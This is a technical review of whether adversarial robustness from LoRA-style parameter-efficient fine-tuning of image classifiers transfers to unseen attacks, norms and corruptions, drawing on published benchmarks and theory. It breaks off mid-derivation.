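# Does adversarial robustness gained in parameter-efficient fine-tuning transfer to unseen attacks and threat models?

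## What does it mean for robustness to transfer to an unseen attack?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. With image classifiers, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers use an attack to alter the training images and train the model to label the altered versions correctly. This takes a great deal of computation for a large model, so some researchers apply it to only a small part of the network. In this approach, called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), they freeze most or all of the weights of a pretrained network (the backbone) and train a few others, which may be newly added. It is still unknown whether a model hardened in this way also withstands alterations that were not used in its training.

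In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted ViT-B, an image classifier with about 85 million weights, to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The classifier had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. In one run, the trainable weights were LoRA modules, small matrices added alongside the frozen weights. The modules were trained on pictures altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes colour values step by step to cause an error. At test time the limit on the changes was 8/255, which conventionally means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. After ordinary training, the network correctly labelled 98.65% of unaltered test pictures but none under a 20-step PGD attack. With the adversarially trained LoRA modules, it correctly labelled 84.11% of unaltered pictures and 49.96%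 of attacked ones.

Suppose a picture of a ship is rotated by fifteen degrees or has a bright sticker on the hull. Many colour values have then changed by far more than 8 steps, and the 49.96% figure does not measure how often the model will still classify the picture as a ship. The model might do well if what it learned from the PGD pictures carries over, or it might do no better than the undefended network.

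### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so that the model makes a mistake. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x) is the label the classifier gives to input x, and y is the true label. An untargeted attack searches for any x′ near x with C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack searches for an x′ near x with C(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker chooses.

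The word "near" needs a limit, because an attacker who may swap the ship for a photograph of a frog needs no skill. The threat model sets that limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that a threat model covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows about any defence, while a black-box attacker has only partial access. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). In nearly all the work on PEFT, the attacker's goal is an untargeted error, so the part of the threat model that matters most here is the set of changes an attacker may make.

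For images, that set is usually a norm ball, which contains all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ε is the budget, and p determines how to measure the size of a change. L-infinity is the largest change to any single colour value, L2 is the straight-line length of the whole change, and L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all colour values. The limit of 8/255 in the ship case is an L-infinity budget.

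Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The LoRA model of Yuan and colleagues scored 49.96% under 20-step PGD, 45.13% under AutoAttack (a fixed ensemble of four attacks) and 56.79% under ZOO, which works without the model's gradients. Because the model was the same in all three tests, the higher score under ZOO is evidence that ZOO is a weaker attack. Each score is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy within the budget, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples.

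Results from different laboratories are even harder to compare. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, also trained LoRA modules of rank 32 on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and measured 41.58% under 20-step PGD and 38.63% under AutoAttack. The two teams' PGD results differ by eight points, which is more than the gain over plain LoRA that either team reports for its own method on that test.

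### Adversarial training with all the weights or a few

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that later work has kept:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the distribution of such pairs. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set S of permitted changes. L is the loss, which grows as the network with weights θ becomes more wrong about the altered image. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that makes the loss largest, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

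There is no practical way to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it by repeating one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the gradient's size, and α sets the length of the step. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the norm ball back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven steps in the same direction would move a value by 14, but the projection stops it at 8. Training alternates between the two problems, first using PGD to alter a batch of images and then taking an ordinary gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch.

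LoRA changes which weights take that second step. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it for adapting language models to new tasks, with no thought of attacks. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where x is now the input to that layer, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the network at first behaves exactly like the backbone, and after training one can add BA into W₀ and run the model at no extra cost.

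At rank 32, LoRA trains one twelfth as many weights as an attention matrix in ViT-B contains. Each attention matrix is 768 by 768 and has 589,824 weights, while B and A have 768 × 32 = 24,576 each, or 49,152 together. Applying LoRA to three attention matrices and the two larger feed-forward matrices in each of the 12 layers gives 4.72 million trainable weights, the figure that Yuan and colleagues report for their LoRA run, compared with 85.15 million for the whole network.

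In adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA, the outer minimization is over A and B alone. The inner maximization stays the same, since the attacker still has access to the whole network, including the frozen weights, and still searches the same S. The objective does not train the model to resist changes outside S, whether the trainer updates 85 million weights or 5 million. Any robustness beyond S is a by-product, and experiments are needed to determine how much of it a small number of trainable weights can produce.

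### Five ways for an attack to be new

Authors use the one word "unseen" for situations that differ a good deal in how hard they are.

The smallest change from the training attack is a new algorithm that searches the same ball, S. In theory, if training made the maximum loss within S small, no attack confined to S could succeed. A failure therefore suggests that the training attack maximized the loss poorly. Mądry and colleagues saw this with FGSM, which takes a single step of length ε. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples showed no robustness to PGD. PGD appeared much more reliable. When the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Even so, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 50.0% under the seven-step PGD attack used in training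 to 45.8% when the same attack ran for 20 steps.

Much of what the PEFT literature calls robustness to unseen attacks is of this mild sort. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao et al., 2024) merges several LoRA modules and describes the result as more robust to unseen attacks. It tests against 20-step PGD, a 20-step attack with a different loss (CW) and AutoAttack, all within the same L-infinity ball of 8/255 used in training. A good score on these tests is useful, but it doesn't measure robustness to the tilted ship. *Elytra* (2025) makes a more modest claim for its LoRA patches. It trains a separate one for each attack and presents robustness across diverse attacks as a further requirement.

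An attack with a larger budget uses the same norm but a larger ball of allowed perturbations. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall, and the important question is how fast. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) and saw accuracy drop sharply shortly beyond that value. The test stops being meaningful above 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than this amount can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier could be robust to such an attack.

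When an unseen attack uses a different norm from the one used in training, its set of allowed changes neither contains the training attack's set nor fits inside it. A model can therefore be robust to one kind of change without having trained on the other. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning, trains with L-infinity changes of at most 4/255 and also tests with an L2 budget of 2.0. That L2 budget allows an attacker to switch four colour values from fully dark to fully bright, which the L-infinity limit forbids. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 4/255 is within the L-infinity limit, but it has an L2 length of about 6, three times the L2 budget.

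Some changes to a picture don't fit any norm well. If a finely striped shirt is shifted sideways by one stripe, nearly every colour value changes a lot, though a person sees the same shirt. Similarly, a norm ball wide enough to include rotations, stickers and fog would also include pictures that nobody could recognise. The *Guide* tests 11 corruptions, including snow, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Such corruptions also differ from attacks because nobody searches for the worst one. Accuracy on blurred pictures measures performance under typical damage, and an attacker who searches for the right rotation angle can still fool a model that does well on them.

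Finally, an adaptive attack may stay inside the original ball, but its designer has studied the defence. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) describes an attacker who discovers that a defence is in place and changes strategy. This matters because of gradient masking, where a defence gives PGD useless gradients and so looks robust even though the adversarial examples still exist. For example, if a defender rounds every colour value before classification, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and PGD stalls. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients, which is the idea behind BPDA. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. Adversarial training with plain LoRA does not obstruct gradients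 in this way, and the model of Yuan and colleagues scored 45.71% under BPDA, close to its AutoAttack score. Gradient masking is a greater concern for methods that add filters or switch between modules at test time.

A model that is robust to every point in a ball is also robust to any attack algorithm that stays in that ball, and to all smaller balls in the same norm. Otherwise, robustness in one of these cases is at best a hint of robustness in another. For example, a model that resists the strongest known L-infinity attack may still fail on a simple rotation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for the physical world, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models for the same reason.

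### New pictures, and two other uses of the same words

Researchers also use "generalisation" to mean robustness to the same attack on new pictures. Wang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes. Under 20-step PGD, their LoRA model's accuracy fell from 41.58% on the original test pictures to 27.10% on the new ones. That loss may matter a great deal in practice, but it shows how robustness depends on the data, since the threat model did not change. The same experiment includes a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those pictures without any attack is relevant to unseen changes, although Wang and colleagues report it under distribution shift.

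Yuan and colleagues use "generalisation" in both senses. They cite the ZOO and BPDA results as proof that their method generalises, and on the same page they say it generalises well because it also works on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where they trained it afresh. The *Guide* uses "robust generalization" more strictly, only for models that trained on one type of perturbation and stay robust to others.

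"Transfer" also has two meanings. In much of the security literature, it means that an adversarial example made against one model also fools another, which helps the attacker. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that examples made against adversarially trained models fool other models more effectively than examples made against ordinary ones. Robustness, by contrast, transfers within a single model when protection against the changes used in training extends to changes that were not used.

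### Counting protection against several threats

Results across several threat models can be combined in more than one way. Suppose a model is tested on ten images against two attacks, one limited in L-infinity and one in L2. It classifies images 1 to 6 correctly under the L-infinity attack and images 5 to 10 correctly under the L2 attack, so its robust accuracy is 60% against each. But it classifies only images 5 and 6 correctly under both, so an attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each image defeats it on the other eight. Its union accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly under every one of the threats, is 20%.

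| Images still correct under L-infinity | Images still correct under L2 | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 60% | 60% |

The second row has the same two accuracies but three times the union accuracy. For two threats with accuracies a and b, the union accuracy can be as high as the smaller of the two and as low as a + b − 100% (or zero, if that is negative). Finding where a model lies in that range requires a record of which images survived each attack.

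The *Guide* adds up accuracies over six datasets and five conditions (clean images, three norms and common corruptions) instead of reporting union accuracy. Its best model scores 19.79 out of 30, an average of 66%. This sum is a fair way to rank models by general performance, but it would give both rows of the table the same score. Even union accuracy slightly overstates robustness, because it assumes that the attacker uses one method at a time. An attacker who rotates the image and then perturbs its pixels can choose from a larger set of changes than the two threat models combined.

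## How well does full adversarial training protect against threats it was not trained on?

Most of what researchers know about unseen threats comes from networks in which adversarial training updated every weight, and these networks are the baseline for judging PEFT. They usually keep much of their robustness when the attacker switches to another norm with a moderate budget, but some attacks that warp the image or overlay patterns on it succeed almost every time. The main benchmarks date from 2019 to 2024, so their figures don't cover newer networks. In 2025, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* extended cross-norm testing to fine-tuned backbones.

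### Putting different attacks on one scale

An L2 budget limits how much the colours change, while the budget for an attack that bends the picture limits how far pixels move. The severity of two such budgets can't be compared directly, so a defence can look excellent against a new attack just because the tester ran the attack too weakly. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* by running every attack at six or seven sizes, 32 versions in all. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each copy trained on one kind of attack up to one maximum size, and they then tested every copy against all 32 versions.

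They used five kinds of attack. Three change colour values within an L-infinity, L2 or L1 limit. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe small patches of a picture, so each change spreads over a whole patch. The elastic attack shifts every pixel slightly, smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and uses PGD to find shifts that fool the network.

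The same team's follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), added adversarial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes) and trained 48 networks. It also introduced a score for one network against one attack A, which the team called unforeseen adversarial robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at a given size ε. ATA is the best accuracy the team obtained at that size by training a ResNet-50 on attack A. A UAR of 100 means that the network was as accurate as networks trained on that attack. For L-infinity, the six sizes run from 1 to 32 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. As the size increases, ATA falls from 84.6% to 12.9%, and it averages 60.5%, so an ordinary network's UAR of 7.3 against L-infinity corresponds to an average accuracy of about 4%.

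In both papers, the attacker had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random. This is harder than causing any error at all, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks and are not comparable to the 49.96% for Yuan and colleagues' LoRA model.

### From one norm to another

The table below shows some of the follow-up's results for L-infinity and L2 training. The last column is the mean UAR over the other six attacks (L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor).

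| Trained on (maximum size) | Accuracy without attack | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity (8) | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity (16) | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity (32) | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 (2,400) | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness carried over well from L2 to L-infinity. The L2-trained network, which was not trained on L-infinity attacks, scored 79.6 against one, not far below the 89.1 of the best network trained on them. L1 training carried over less well. A network trained on large L1 perturbations scored 87 against L1 attacks and 59 against L-infinity attacks, though 59 is still eight times the score of the network without adversarial training.

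In the other direction, the result depended on the training budget. With an L-infinity budget of 8, the network scored 72.0 against L2. Raising the budget to 32 lowered that score to 41.9, and the mean score over the six other attacks also fell. Kang and colleagues conclude that the heavier training fits L-infinity distortions at the expense of everything else. A developer who tested only against L-infinity would pick the network trained at 16, even though the one trained at 8 resists every other threat in the table better.

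Later and much stronger networks show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested four adversarially trained networks as baselines for their own defence. All four are large convolutional networks (WRN-70-16) trained with extra images from a diffusion model, either DDPM or the newer EDM. For the norm attacks, the team used AutoAttack with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. StAdv, in the last column, is a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly. Kang and colleagues adapted it to create their elastic attack.

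| Trained on | Extra pictures from | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | DDPM | 88.87% | 63.28% | 64.65% | 4.88% |
| L2 | DDPM | 93.16% | 49.41% | 81.05% | 5.27% |
| L-infinity | EDM | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| L2 | EDM | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

The L-infinity network in the third row transfers imperfectly to L2. It does about as well under L2 as under L-infinity, but a network trained against L2 reaches 84.77% under the same L2 attack, which is 15 points higher. For this comparison, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) propose the competitiveness ratio in *MultiRobustBench*. It is 100 times a network's accuracy under an attack, divided by the best accuracy that any network can reach under it, which they estimate in practice by adversarial training. If we treat the two EDM networks as the best available, the ratio is 82 for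 L-infinity training under the L2 attack and 75 for L2 training under the L-infinity attack.

The budgets account for some of the difference between those two numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.74. The L2 network trained on changes no longer than 0.5, so the L-infinity test uses changes up to three and a half times as long. Chen and colleagues also used only 512 test pictures, so each norm result is uncertain by about two points, which is much smaller than the gaps of 15 points or more.

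### Attacks that no norm describes well

Under the spatial attack StAdv, the same four networks fail almost completely. The EDM network trained on L-infinity classifies 15 of the 512 pictures correctly. It is nearly eight points more robust than its DDPM counterpart against the attack used in training, but no better against StAdv. A network can resist StAdv at this strength, since one trained on changes limited by an estimate of how visible they are to people scored 39.65%, although it got fewer unattacked pictures right (75.59%).

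StAdv could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at a wider range of attacks. A 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first posted in 2019 by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, presents nineteen attacks outside the norms and uses eight of them in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark on the full ImageNet. Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most harm. "Wood" lays rings like wood grain over the picture. "Glitch" greys the picture out, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. "Pixel" turns the picture into coarse blocks, and "Kaleidoscope" covers it with coloured polygons. The team checked with human viewers that the pictures remained recognisable at the strength used for the main results.

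Their score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks, with no adjustment for how hard each attack is. The results for three ResNet-50 networks follow.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on L-infinity (8/255) | Trained on L2 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
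| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| No attack | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Full adversarial training gives partial protection against most unseen attacks, but almost none against Gabor noise and Kaleidoscope with either training norm. L-infinity training raised accuracy under adversarial snow from almost zero to 15.6%, compared with 38.9% for the same network under an L-infinity attack of 4/255. The training also lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 20 points.

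Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, as Kang and colleagues did in 2019, but the case for it is weaker than the average scores suggest. In the table above, L2's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. The 2019 evidence for L2 was broader. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, L2-trained networks did slightly worse than L-infinity networks under L-infinity attacks but better under all the others. L2's advantage also disappears on a CIFAR-10 version of the newer benchmark when generated images make the training set a thousand times larger, with L2 training reaching a UA2 of 51.2% and L-infinity training 51.5%, each at half its usual budget.

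Models can also have some robustness to these attacks without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images without adversarial training, has a UA2 of 27.7%, slightly above the 25.8% of a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B, after L-infinity training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network with extensive ordinary pretraining, scores 0.0% under an L-infinity attack of 4/255 but 19.2% on UA2. PEFT starts from backbones of this kind, so a good result on unseen attacks after PEFT may be due more to the backbone than to the adversarial training. Separating the two effects requires testing the same backbone before fine-tuning.

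### Training on bent pictures

Transfer is poor in the opposite direction too. In the 2019 follow-up, a network trained on strong elastic attacks had a UAR of 91 against elastic attacks and 31 against L-infinity. Converted back into average accuracies over the six sizes, that is about 61% and 19%. An ordinary network manages 4% under L-infinity, so some protection did carry over, but more training on the elastic attack reduced it:

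| Maximum size in elastic training | UAR, elastic | UAR, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 37 |
| 4 | 81 | 36 |
| 8 | 91 | 31 |

Kang and colleagues had already seen this in their first paper. Once the maximum size in elastic training reached 4, further increases generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other kinds. The decline appeared across the whole range of sizes, so they could rule out an unlucky choice of budget as the cause. They were less sure that the elastic attack had found the worst distortions, even though it used three times as many training steps as the other attacks.

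*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained on StAdv, an attack that makes small spatial shifts. The network classified 86.2% of unattacked pictures correctly, but only 0.1% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. A network trained on ReColor, an attack that recolours the picture, classified 8.5% correctly under the same L-infinity attack. On CIFAR-10, training on either small spatial shifts or L-infinity changes gives close to zero protection against the other, the least for any pair of threats that researchers commonly test.

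### Whether more robustness to the trained attack helps

All these comparisons involve a handful of networks. Li and colleagues used 706 to test whether networks that are more robust to the threat they were trained on are also more robust to unseen ones. They took 187 of the networks from published work and trained the rest themselves. They measured each network's robust accuracy under the threat model it was trained on and under six others. Two of these were norm attacks, one with a larger budget in the trained norm and one in a different norm. The other four were StAdv, ReColor, PPGD and LPA. PPGD and LPA limit the perturbation by a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's internal features.

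For each unseen threat, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a network's unseen robustness from its seen robustness. R² measures how well the line fits, from 0 if seen robustness doesn't help predict unseen robustness to 1 if it predicts it perfectly.

Robustness to the attack used in training predicted robustness to ReColor and to both unseen norm attacks well. For the norm attacks, R² was above 0.7 in every setting, and it was higher when the unseen attack had a larger budget in the same norm than when it used a different norm. The relation was weak for PPGD. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained on L-infinity attacks, it was close to zero for StAdv and LPA, and progress against L-infinity attacks has brought practically no progress against StAdv.

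R² describes how robustness varies from one network to the next, so it does not give the level of protection. Li and colleagues list a plain ResNet-18, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, that scores 49.4% under the threat it was trained on, 45.5% on average under the two unseen norm attacks and 19.1% on average under the other four. The 45.5% slightly overstates its robustness because the L2 attack in that average has a mild budget of 0.5.

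The networks that score highest under the trained threat lose the most under unseen ones. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity training, the top-ranked network scores 70.7% under the trained threat and averages 35.8% under the six unseen ones. A network near the bottom of the published table scores 43.3% and 24.8%, so the top network's lead shrinks from 27 points to 11.

Networks trained against L-infinity attacks lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy under unseen threats on CIFAR-10 and 22 points on ImageNet. Networks trained against L2 attacks lost an average of 42 points on CIFAR-10, but this does not prove that L2 training generalises worse, because the test attacks were far more severe than those used in training. These networks were trained with an L2 budget of 0.5 and tested with an L2 budget of 1 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

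Li and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy under the threat it was trained on. The lines predict that it would average 52% under the six unseen threats after L-infinity training, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 35% after L2 training on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity predictions assume that a trend seen in networks with at most about 70% robust accuracy continues unchanged for another 30 points. They are also least reliable for threats such as StAdv, where the line hardly fits the data. The predictions seem sound as a warning against relying on higher L-infinity scores alone, but they are not certain, since a few networks already depart from the trend.

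One of them is a network that Pang and colleagues trained in 2020. It ranks 70th under the threat it was trained on, with 53.8%, but averages 46.2% under the unseen ones, ten points more than the leader. The six attacks are the same for every network, so confirming a score this far from the trend would require an adaptive attack.

Architecture and size also mattered. Of the designs that Li and colleagues compared, vision transformers exceeded the trend by the most. Larger networks were more robust to both seen and unseen threats, but their gain against unseen threats was much smaller than the trend predicted. PEFT experiments mostly use large vision transformers, so the effects of architecture and size may work against each other in those experiments.

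### When the attacker can choose

An average over several attacks measures robustness against an attacker who picks one without regard to the network. Dai and colleagues also looked at the worst case. They attacked 16 defended networks, including some designed to withstand several threats, with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, making 180 attacks per network. The types included norm attacks, spatial shifts, colour changes, the elastic and JPEG attacks, and attacks with a perceptual limit.

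The defences had made progress on average across these attacks, but every one of the 16 networks did worse than random guessing under the attack that hurt it most. That result depends on the range of attack strengths, because a single very strong attack is enough to produce it. It would be less alarming if nobody would expect a network to withstand the strongest versions. However, the calculation is lenient in that it applies the same worst attack to every picture. Union accuracy, which lets the attacker choose a different attack for each picture, could only be equal or lower.

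In the early experiments, adding a second norm to the training barely improved protection against unseen attacks. When Kang and colleagues trained on L-infinity and L2 together, which took twice the compute, the best mean UAR over the six other attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Ordinary damage to pictures

Natural snow, blur and noise are also unseen changes, but robustness to them differs from robustness to optimized attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared each of their attacks with a version that used random settings instead of searching for the most harmful ones. Performance on the random versions correlated with performance on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted images. When PGD optimized the settings, the results looked more like those for norm attacks.

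*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within a given architecture. Pretraining on more data improved natural robustness, while adversarial training improved adversarial robustness, especially in transformers.

Images can also be both corrupted and attacked. Li and colleagues ran the attack used in training on images that already contained Gaussian noise, and robust accuracy fell by 9 points on average. It fell by 46 points for one network, from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022). That network ranked 22nd of several hundred on clean test images, and its ordinary robustness score did not reveal the weakness.

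Methods designed only to handle natural corruption offer no protection from attackers. CARD-Deck, which ranked first on a public leaderboard for corrupted images, kept 83.5% accuracy on the altered and newly collected test sets of *OODRobustBench*. Its accuracy fell to 1.0% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255 and averaged 0.0% under the six other threats.

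## Why does robustness to one threat not guarantee robustness to another?

Adversarial training makes a network resist one set of input changes. Other attackers mostly use changes that lie partly outside that set, so the protection may not carry over. This leaves open whether one network could be trained to resist both sets, and whether measurements on the trained threat can predict the loss under a new one. Theorists have studied both questions, but their results offer little guidance on how many weights a developer should train.

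### The shapes of the norm balls

An L-infinity attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 moves it to a corner of the L-infinity ball. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, that corner is at the L2 distance of 1.74 given earlier (√3,072 × 8/255) and at an L1 distance of 96 (3,072 × 8/255). An L2 attacker can't reach it, because the usual L2 limit is only 0.5. But the L2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on a single colour value and move it by 127.5/255, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

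The table gives the largest change each ball allows by each measure. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) describes 12 as the common choice of L1 budget.

| Ball | Change to one colour value | L2 length | L1 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| L2, 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 | 28 |
| L1, 12 | 255/255 | 3.5 | 12 |

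None of the three balls contains another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state the general condition for inputs with d values and two norms p < q:

ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q

On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.031 and an L2 ball of radius 0.5 each contain perturbations that the other does not. A developer could cover both by training with an L2 budget of 1.74, which is large enough to contain the whole L-infinity ball. The network would then also have to resist perturbations that change three colour values from fully dark to fully bright.

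At the usual budgets, containment guarantees robustness only to small changes in the other norm. If a network withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5, it also withstands every L-infinity change of up to 0.5/√3,072, but that is only about 2.3/255, compared with the usual budget of 8/255. Perfect robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes of up to only 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

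The L2 and L-infinity balls overlap. An L2 attacker who spreads the change evenly moves each value by 2.3/255, which is well inside the L-infinity ball, and only more concentrated changes fall outside it. When Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks, however, none of the adversarial examples from the L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none from the L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball. This fits their later results for a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks, which had 59.7% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 6.3% under L1 attacks.

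Robustness to two norms can also protect against a third. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, so if the whole L1 ball and the whole L-infinity ball lie on the correct side, every point on a straight line between them does too. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the two balls combined has a radius of 0.22, but including the points in between raises this to about 0.6. A linear classifier that resists both attacks therefore resists L2 changes of 0.5 without having trained on them.

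The linear argument is only a rule of thumb for ReLU networks, because they are linear only in patches, which may be smaller than the balls. Croce and Hein tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. They chose pairs for which the argument predicts about the same L2 robustness, although the guaranteed L2 radius ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The L2 results were similar for every pair, as predicted. For a model trained on only one norm, the argument gives no reason to expect robustness beyond that norm's ball, because the ball already contains every line between its own points.

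### A problem in which no classifier resists both attacks

If the balls don't contain each other, a developer can still hope for a network that resists both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data there is no such network. Their examples have a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

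x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

The feature x₀ is strong because it usually reveals the label by itself. Each of the others is weak because it comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted only slightly, by η, towards the label. Together, however, the weak features are very informative. Suppose that p₀ is 95%, α is 2 and there are 10,000 weak features, so that η is 0.02. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

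One attacker has an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.04. This is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that all of them point to the wrong label, but far too little to flip the strong feature. The other attacker has an L1 budget of 2, which is exactly enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 would cost 400. Two simple rules then perform as follows:

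| Rule | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Follow the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. The robust accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than that of a classifier that always answers +1, which is right half the time under either attack.

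The proof rests on an ambiguity. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features point to −1. It may be a +1 example whose weak features the L-infinity attacker has shifted, or a −1 example whose strong feature the L1 attacker has flipped. Both have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Let p be the probability that it answers +1 to such inputs, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 to the reverse kind, with a strong feature for −1 and weak features for +1. Then

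accuracy under L-infinity = ½(1 + p − q)

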